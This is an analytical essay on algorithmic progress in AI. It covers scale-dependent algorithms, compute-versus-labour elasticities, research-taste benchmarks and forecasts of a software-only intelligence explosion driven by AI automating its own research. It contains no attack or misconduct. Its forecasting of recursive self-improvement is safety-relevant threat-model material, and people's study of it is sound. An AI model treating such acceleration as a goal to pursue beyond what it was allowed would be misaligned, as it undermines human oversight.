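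Kaplan thinks this could continue. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold at which some American AI laws begin to apply. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said progress may speed up once AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. Both men work for Anthropic, which had compute equivalent to more than a million H100s for its experiments and products, so their evidence is of little use in judging what a group with a thousand could find.

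### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Another worry for a group with few chips is that some algorithms may do little for it, even when they are free. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one improvement from a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. The improvements included newer ways to represent word order, keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and adjust parameters during training. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the modern type of network, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain from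 all of them together was only 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlap. Adding generous estimates from other research for three things the team hadn't tested (better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token) brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

The ablations used very small models, so the team checked whether the gains grow with model size. It trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM, the standard design before 2017, reads a text one token after another and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, relates every token directly to all the earlier ones. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach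 a lower one.

The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute because the two follow scaling laws with different exponents. For each design, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks roughly as C^(−a), where C is compute. If a is larger for the Transformer, the ratio between the compute the LSTM and the Transformer need to reach the same loss is a power of C, so it keeps growing as C does. By the team's extrapolation, the Transformer's lead grew about 63% a year simply because developers were using 4.1 times as much compute each year. That is a little more than a doubling for every tenfold increase in compute. A *scale-dependent algorithm* is one whose benefit grows with compute.

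The team also identified a better rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. A group led by the same Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, published the original rule in 2020, but it favoured larger models too strongly. DeepMind's Chinchilla project corrected it in 2022, finding that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in small runs, but their results differ more in larger ones.

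Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for a notable model in 2023, the gains come to

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data, tokenisation or a long tail of small inventions may account for the rest. Spread over eleven years it is a gain of 2.1-fold a year. (The older estimate, spread over the same eleven years, comes to 2.5-fold, so the two are closer than the usual comparison with 2.8 suggests.)

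The extrapolation from 29 million parameters to a notable model of 2023 is long, so a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the 352 considerably. Hardly anyone has tuned LSTMs at large scale, and a well-tuned one might do better than the extrapolation predicts. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Its more general point, that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the method chosen for comparison, doesn't rely on the exact numbers. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it shows no algorithmic progress relative to ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two.

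On this account, small developers gain less from better algorithms. In runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that hardware gained if it followed Moore's law. But even one H100 can go far beyond that scale. At 40% utilisation, it can perform about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, the scale at which the Transformer's lead reaches the hundreds. An open project with a few dozen chips therefore already gets nearly all the benefit of the 2010s' inventions. But it may be unable to recognise the next one. If an improvement looks mediocre in a small trial and excellent in a large one, a group that can only run small trials will discard it.

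### Davidson's reply

Scale dependence also matters for whether AI progress could speed up on a fixed stock of chips. Models of a software-only intelligence explosion depend on the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If past efficiency gains came partly from growing training runs, estimates of that return are too high. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts this argument but thinks the correction is small.

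In his example, which uses invented figures, mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones in runs of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient in runs of 10^25. Researchers discover them in 2020, when the largest runs take 10^22 FLOP, and developers then scale up a thousandfold. Crediting the discovery with a fourfold gain would include the effect of the extra compute. On fixed hardware, the gain would have stayed close to its initial size.

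Davidson doubts that AI companies measure progress over such long stretches. In his next example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It works out that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, and so reports a gain of

10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3.

To remove the effect of scale, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is a factor of 2.5. Measured in doublings, the corrected rate of progress and the return to research are both about a quarter lower.

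Measuring more often shrinks the error further. If the benefit of mixture-of-experts models in Davidson's example rises steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, measuring across a thousandfold scale-up makes the discovery look 2.2 times as valuable as it was. Measuring across a threefold scale-up, which takes a year in his example, overstates its value by 13%, and measuring every three months overstates it by 3%.

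The reply depends on how companies calculate their figures, so Davidson asks them to publish the comparison with the smaller run. The reply is weaker for long historical series, such as the one from 2012 to 2023, because the extra compute accumulated over years. It also does not address the difficulty of spotting a scale-dependent improvement in the first place. A laboratory with fixed hardware could run trials only up to the size its chips allow.

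### What past innovations cost to develop

Some evidence suggests that finding good algorithms has often taken little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, two of the strongest open-weight models of 2024. For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP used to develop it and the speed of the hardware its inventors used. He then asked how many would have been possible if a rule had limited researchers' compute.

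About half of the algorithmic advances would still have been possible under a strict cap, whether it limited total compute to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 or hardware to the equivalent of eight H100s. If GPT-2 took roughly 10^21 FLOP, one H100 at 40% utilisation would reach the first cap in 29 days, which would cost around $1,400 at $2 an hour. Renting eight H100s for a year at the same rate would cost about $140,000. Barnett concluded that such caps would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is encouraging for open projects, since a university department or a few determined volunteers could afford either budget.

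Counting innovations treats them all as equally valuable, but Gundlach and colleagues found that a very few produced most of the gains. The two big ones were the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The Transformer would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap. Its inventors at Google reported in 2017 that training their largest version took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 2% of the cap, though they must have run other trials too. The Chinchilla rule, at least as DeepMind established it, would have exceeded the cap. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to work out the rule, then trained one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens to confirm it. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, that last model alone took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, several hundred times the cap.

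The catalogue also contains only ideas that worked. Researchers who don't know in advance which ideas will work must also use compute on the ones that fail, and a laboratory that wants to adopt somebody else's idea still tests it with its own data and at its own scale. This helps to reconcile Barnett's finding that inventions can require little compute with the Allen Institute's use of 82% of its compute for development. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, Barnett found that the compute required had doubled each year. The compute of notable models grew faster, fourfold each year, so even these innovations took a shrinking fraction of what the leaders had.

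### If algorithms follow compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker take nearly the opposite view of where algorithms come from, treating algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute. They measure capability by METR's *time horizon*, the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Both the time horizon and the compute behind it grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025.

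A simple version of their reasoning assumes that the time horizon depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If growth in efficiency is proportional to growth in compute, because more chips allow more and larger experiments, then growth in the time horizon must also be proportional to growth in compute.

The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every six months while compute grew fourfold a year, and compute growth now slows to twofold a year, halving its doublings per year. If algorithms contributed half of the progress and keep improving at the same rate, the time horizon would double every eight months. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, it would double every twelve months.

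The assumption also rules out a software-only intelligence explosion from the outset, as Whitfill and colleagues note, because with a fixed stock of chips there would be no growth in compute for algorithms to follow. This is a consequence of the assumption, not evidence against such an explosion. The steady trends from 2019 to 2025 can't settle the question either, because chips, staff and budgets all grew over those years and any of them could have caused the improvement in algorithms.

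Kaplan's disclosure can be reconciled with the model. Anthropic's algorithms improved rapidly while most of its final runs stayed under 10^26 FLOP, but its total spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, which left far more for experiments. Barnett's catalogue is harder to reconcile with the model. If half of the useful inventions needed no more compute than GPT-2, a slowdown at the largest laboratories should leave that half within reach of anyone with a few chips and a good idea. But counting inventions doesn't show how much that half would be worth without the half that needed more compute.

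## Can better researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Barnett's catalogue lists the compute used to develop each algorithm, but not how many people worked on it or how good they were. More researchers, or better ones, might have found the same algorithms with fewer experiments. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a lab could add AI researchers much faster than it could add chips.

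Some people doubt that AI can improve itself quickly on a fixed stock of chips because they think even better researchers would soon be waiting for experiment results. They argue that machine learning ideas need testing, and that better planning gets more out of each experiment only up to a point. After that, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find and each needs more experiments than the last. Tom Davidson describes this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but argues that it is weaker than it looks.

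### The objection as a formula

Economists describe this kind of bottleneck with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

F is effective research effort, K is experimental compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Compute and labour are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so a simpler one, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), replaces it.

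Doubling both inputs doubles F whatever the elasticity. The elasticity matters when one input grows alone. Suppose the weights are equal (γ = 0.5), compute stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 1,000. Research effort, which starts at 1, becomes

- 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2 if σ = 0.5
- √1,000 ≈ 32 if σ = 1
- (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266 if σ = 2.

When the elasticity is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the remaining compute term limits how high research effort can go. The next table gives research effort for several elasticities, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

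| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

Equal weights may overstate labour's contribution. In a competitive market, the weight on compute should match its share of research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, puts that share at 59 to 75% for AI companies. With a weight of two-thirds on compute and an elasticity of 1, a thousand times the labour gives only 10 times the research effort, compared with 32 times under equal weights.

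### What the spending of four laboratories suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what laboratories buy. If chips get cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that can easily replace people with compute will buy a great deal more compute per employee. One that can't will buy only a little more. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the production function implies

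ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1−γ)),

where H is the number of human staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee rises 100-fold when σ is 2, but only about threefold when σ is 0.5.

The data cover 27 firm-years (one firm-year is one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from company accounts where available, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu estimated a slope of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after they allowed for mistakes in the data.

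They then tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of near-frontier experiments, E, rather than raw compute:

E = xK/T.

T is the compute a laboratory uses to train its released models, and x says how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run a thousandth the size of the final one is informative enough, x is 1,000. Putting E into the production function in place of K adds a term to the estimating equation:

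ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T.

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with data errors included. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, so the estimate is best read as about zero. If so, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

The two answers differ so much because chips became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose chips get ten times cheaper relative to wages, final training runs use a thousand times as much compute, and a laboratory responds by buying 30 times as much experimental compute per employee. For raw compute, the price fell tenfold and the quantity rose 30-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5. But a frontier-size experiment costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory can run only a thirty-third as many per employee. Since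 the quantity fell by less than the price rose, the elasticity is about 0.76. The same purchases therefore make compute and labour look like substitutes when measured in raw compute, but complements when measured in frontier-size experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods. The first was usually between 1.5 and 2.8, but fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. The second stayed close to zero or below it. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, although 0.89 is below 1, which indicates complements, and its margin of error includes 1.

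Experimental compute is the weakest part of the data. No laboratory had published a series, so the data rely on the assumption that every laboratory in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training. The ratio comes from press reports that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research and $3 billion on training in 2024. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two, and much of the "training" money probably paid for experiments.

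If T means final runs, as it does in the equation, the true ratio is nearly the reverse. Denain and Wu's later estimates imply that for every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research compute, Z.ai about seven and MiniMax more than three. (Cheryl Wu worked on both studies.) An error of the same factor every year wouldn't bias the results, because the equation's separate constant for each company would absorb it, but a change in the ratio over time would. At the Allen Institute, which isn't in the sample, the ratio seems to have risen from about one to one to more than four to one within a few generations of models.

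This problem affects the second estimate more than the first. If experimental compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Training compute also then appears on both sides of the equation, so it automatically accounts for most of the variation. The remaining variation, which is how headcounts changed with wages and chip prices, determines σ. This is weak evidence that researchers are useless without large experiments.

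Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The evidence review in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) in effect reaches the same conclusion. It finds that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether this is necessary.

### Is the bottleneck weaker in AI research?

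Before anyone had estimated an elasticity for AI research, researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. If researchers and computing power are given equal weight, that elasticity means that no number of AI researchers could make progress more than about six times faster. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speedup to between about 2 and 100 times.

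Davidson thinks these figures are a poor guide because, in the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands or more. In the table above, ten times the labour gives 2.4 times the effort at an elasticity of 0.71 and 3.2 times at an elasticity of 1, a difference that would be hard to detect in messy data. But with unlimited labour, effort stays below 6 times its starting level at 0.71 and has no ceiling at 1.

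Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because companies need time to work out how to use a newly plentiful input well. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks instead of decades. He also points out that the economic studies count workers without measuring how clever they are. In a survey he cites, eight human AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at a laboratory became as good as its best employee. Their median answer was six times as fast. Eight guesses aren't much evidence, but the effect of ability is relevant because AI systems that do research may become better as well as more numerous.

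Davidson also argues that compute isn't quite a fixed input. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs to research then grow without any new hardware.

Sceptics can reply that only experiments close to frontier size are worth running. As algorithms improve, the frontier model improves too, and a laboratory that trains it with 10% of its chips can still run only ten experiments of that size at a time. Henry Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, treats this as a crux of the debate. His team's research suggests that the algorithms that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate.

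Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, which would raise x in the second version of the production function. Davidson also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips over the past ten years. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it once could, yet algorithms have kept improving.

The historical argument is weaker for a single leading laboratory than for the world. If Anthropic's final training runs are growing more slowly than its total compute, which Kaplan's disclosure makes plausible, the company can run more near-frontier experiments every year. Its recent progress therefore isn't evidence that a laboratory can keep making progress with fewer.

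Davidson also finds the ceilings hard to believe. A million excellent researchers could test ideas in smaller runs, stop failing experiments early, speed up every piece of software and think much harder about what to try. A limit below ten times today's speed seems implausible to him, and one below 30 times somewhat doubtful, so he puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This estimate is his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he grants that a sceptic could still accept a low ceiling.

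He adds that AI has several possible routes to improvement, including better software around a finished model, and progress can continue if any one of them avoids the bottleneck. Labour could in principle replace compute completely, because enough AI workers could do a training run's arithmetic themselves. But those workers also run on chips, and would use far more compute than they saved.

If he is right about the range, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research effort between 10 and 32 times as large, a difference he considers minor. A hundred-thousandfold increase would make it between 20 and 316 times as large. A shortage of compute would then do little to stop an acceleration at the start but could well stop it later. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40% chance that better software alone could provide the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

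### Experiments on research itself

More theory is unlikely to settle this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models whether AI labour can replace human labour. It acknowledges that experiments could be a bottleneck, but leaves the other roles of compute to later work. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* cites the wildly different estimates of the elasticity as a reason to look beyond this kind of production function.

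Ho and Whitfill argue that economists have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that the best way to learn more is to experiment. They propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. If groups with a tenth of the compute found nearly as much, the bottleneck would be weak. They also propose taking algorithms that work in small training runs and testing them in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data, because a large share might make an explosion less likely.

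Few organisations could run the second experiment properly, because it requires enough compute for a frontier training run. A university could test whether a method still works at ten times the size, but not at ten thousand times. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments would resolve everything. Some discoveries have to be made in sequence, and researchers must wait for a run to finish before they can read its results, however many of them there are.

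Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly assign both labour and compute to teams. Because this would be expensive, they propose AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. It would be cheaper still to survey managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would not easily distinguish between the elasticities that matter. Under the production function above, doubling the researchers while holding compute fixed raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1, and by 46% if it is 2. Few managers could guess that precisely. Tenfold changes in research labour would separate the cases much better, and AI labour is the only kind that a laboratory could increase tenfold for a few weeks and then cut back.

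### Research taste as a way to save compute

All these calculations treat labour as a quantity, but one good experiment can replace several bad ones. *Research taste* is skill at choosing and designing the experiments that teach the most. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure it in language models, describes it as a multiplier on the efficiency of compute. In the production function, taste multiplies K, so it is most valuable when compute is a severe bottleneck. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers only doubled research effort. If they also learned twice as much from each experiment, research effort would quadruple.

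Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this skill directly in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended research problems, on topics including pretraining, fine-tuning and defending models against hostile prompts, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. They also published a sample problem that isn't used in the test. The task is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text for a small model with fixed training code, from a pool of about 5 billion tokens in nine languages.

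In each attempt, the model under test acts as the Researcher. It reads the problem, describes an experiment in words and receives a report of the results. A second AI agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill don't affect the results. Each attempt can last up to 120 hours, during which the Researcher can use a single H100 for 40 hours and think without any further limit.

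Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same Coder and budgets, after several hours of paid background reading. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a compute multiplier of 2.3, meaning it typically needed about 17 hours on the chip to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied widely between problems. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

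The multiplier for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The 95% interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months. Final scores, measured against the experts' results, have not accelerated in this way and have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

This is possible because scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of another may have passed the other's final score many hours earlier. The scoring rule widens the gap because it counts the weaker attempt's full 40 hours, even if that attempt stopped improving after 25. The hours saved matter most to someone short of chips, but the slower trend is a better guide to how much good research a fixed budget can produce.

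One test came close to the experiments on substitution that economists want. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think more while keeping its experimental compute the same. In the most demanding version, the model had to keep generating text between experiments until it reached 200,000 tokens or the current experiment finished. It began to predict results and write down conditions for stopping a run. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain, and the total cost of an attempt rose by 53%.

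At those prices, extra thought cost more than extra chip time. Forty hours on the chip cost $100, so 38% more time would have cost $38, while 53% of the total bill was at least $53. Extra thought is worth buying only if more chips aren't available or the result is urgent.

### What a fixed Coder and one chip leave out

Splitting the work between Researcher and Coder doesn't seem to have held the models back. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when the roles were separated, a difference well within the margin of error. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't make this comparison for the human experts, who may be used to learning from their own code and logs. The multiplier also applies only to work with this Coder. A stronger one might help a poor Researcher more than a good one, or the reverse.

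Every problem had a clear score that took only minutes to compute, which is rare in frontier research. On four problems, the models weren't shown the scoring method and had to build their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts it was compared with still had the score, so the drop probably overstates how far the model would trail people if neither had it.

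In the strongest human attempts, researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the human ones did either, so a limit of 40 hours on one chip may simply favour combining known methods.

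TasteVal supplies the problem, but a working researcher also has to choose one, and that skill is harder to score. For a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, Anthropic estimated that human researchers would agree with its experts' preferences only 77% of the time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the resulting proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models often picked similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This test would score a good idea badly if no scientist had published it, so it measures resemblance to human researchers as much as taste.

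TasteVal differs from frontier research most in the size of its experiments. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 6 × 10^19 FLOP in 40 hours, less than a millionth of a final training run of 10^26 FLOP. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can tell from small runs which algorithms will work well in large ones, which is the ability at issue in the disagreement over near-frontier experiments. Its results apply more directly to a university group or a volunteer project, whose experiments are often about this size. Such a group can rent the same model as a laboratory with a million chips, but if both get the 2.3-fold saving, the ratio of their effective computing power stays the same.

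## Would progress speed up if hardware stayed fixed?

If better research taste leads to algorithms that make the next model a better researcher, that model could get more out of the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues worked out the condition under which this cycle speeds up on fixed hardware, then tried to estimate the quantities in it.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, C the capability of the AI, and R research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. Economists often assume that efficiency grows at the rate

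g_A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises.

Now suppose that a laboratory's staff and chips stay the same. Research effort can then grow only if the AI gets more capable, and the AI can get more capable only if the algorithms improve. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by c%, and a 1% rise in capability raises research effort by e%, then R is proportional to A^(e×c). Substituting this into the first formula gives

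g_A = constant × A^(λ×e×c − β).

Progress speeds up if the exponent is above zero, which is the same as

(λ/β) × e × c > 1.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. Researchers can estimate it without knowing λ or β. When efficiency grows at a steady rate g_A, the extra research effort must offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ × g_R = β × g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Rearranging gives r = g_A/g_R.

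Progress therefore accelerates on its own if three numbers multiply to more than 1: the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. If the product is below 1, algorithms still improve on fixed hardware, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks using the method of the Rosetta Stone paper. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds as much, then c, the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), is 6.5.

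The condition becomes 1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so each extra point must add about 15% to research effort. Equivalently, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which must at least double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

There is very little direct evidence on e. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points less. Studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is

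ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9% a point. The three numbers then multiply to 0.56. To reach 1, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, since staff were reporting on their own work and human labour is only one input to research. A twofold gain would give about 4% per point. But the 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on growth rates that researchers dispute. The first row of this table uses the published calibration, and the others use higher estimates of algorithmic progress.

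| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6× | 3× | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10× | 3× | 2.1 | 7.3% |
| 10× | 6× | 1.3 | 12% |

With tenfold progress and threefold growth in effort, a gain of 9% a point would already be enough. The last row may be more realistic for 2026, when laboratories were rapidly putting more compute into AI researchers. The finding that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on the growth rates assumed.

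Research budgets offer another way to estimate e. If companies spend them efficiently, e is roughly the share that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much a point of capability is worth compared with running more copies. Estimates from 2023 imply a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. On those figures, e could reach 0.15 only if running AI researchers took at least half of all research spending, which makes even 9% a point look high. However, models could do little research when those estimates were made.

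Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but may soon be, because e appears to be rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent jump. If research effort rose by a third over the first ten points and tripled over the last six, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last six points would have added 18%. Two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit where they work, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

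### Forethought's forecasts

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) starts from a later point, when AI already does all of a company's research. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Eth and Davidson count any improvement in ability as the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. This makes e × c equal to 1 by definition, so whether progress speeds up depends only on r.

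Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a month. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Progress could therefore be very fast for a year even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

Eth and Davidson draw on Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They give the most weight to the estimate for image recognition, 1.4. After adding gains that these estimates miss, they estimate that r is between 1 and 4. They then lower this range to between 0.5 and 2, because compute for experiments grew throughout the period studied but would not grow if hardware stayed fixed.

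Davidson and Tom Houlden set out the adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start from the training efficiency of image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models, which counts double | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Stop the growth of experimental compute | 3 |
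| Remove gains that came from working at ever larger scales | 1.7 |
| Allow for the easier improvements being gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are educated guesses. The second decides the result, since without it the same sequence ends at about 0.6. The fifth, a correction for scale-dependent algorithms, cuts r by 44%, compared with a quarter in Davidson's later worked example.

Davidson and Houlden let r vary between 0.4 and 3.6 in their simulations, which gives it about a 60% chance of starting above 1. They imagine that when AI takes over research, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as able as the human and thinking 30 times as fast. From surveys of researchers and a simple economic model, they estimate that software would then improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They also assume that software can become between a million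 and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches a limit, and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit.

The simulations give a probability of about 60% that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten. The probabilities of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. Three years of progress here means a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

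Most of the compression comes from the initial jump in research speed. In the median case, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. But an eightfold speed-up that lasts a year yields eight years of software progress, even without further acceleration. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this equals four years of overall progress. Anyone who thinks automation would only double the speed of research should expect much less compression, even if r is above 1.

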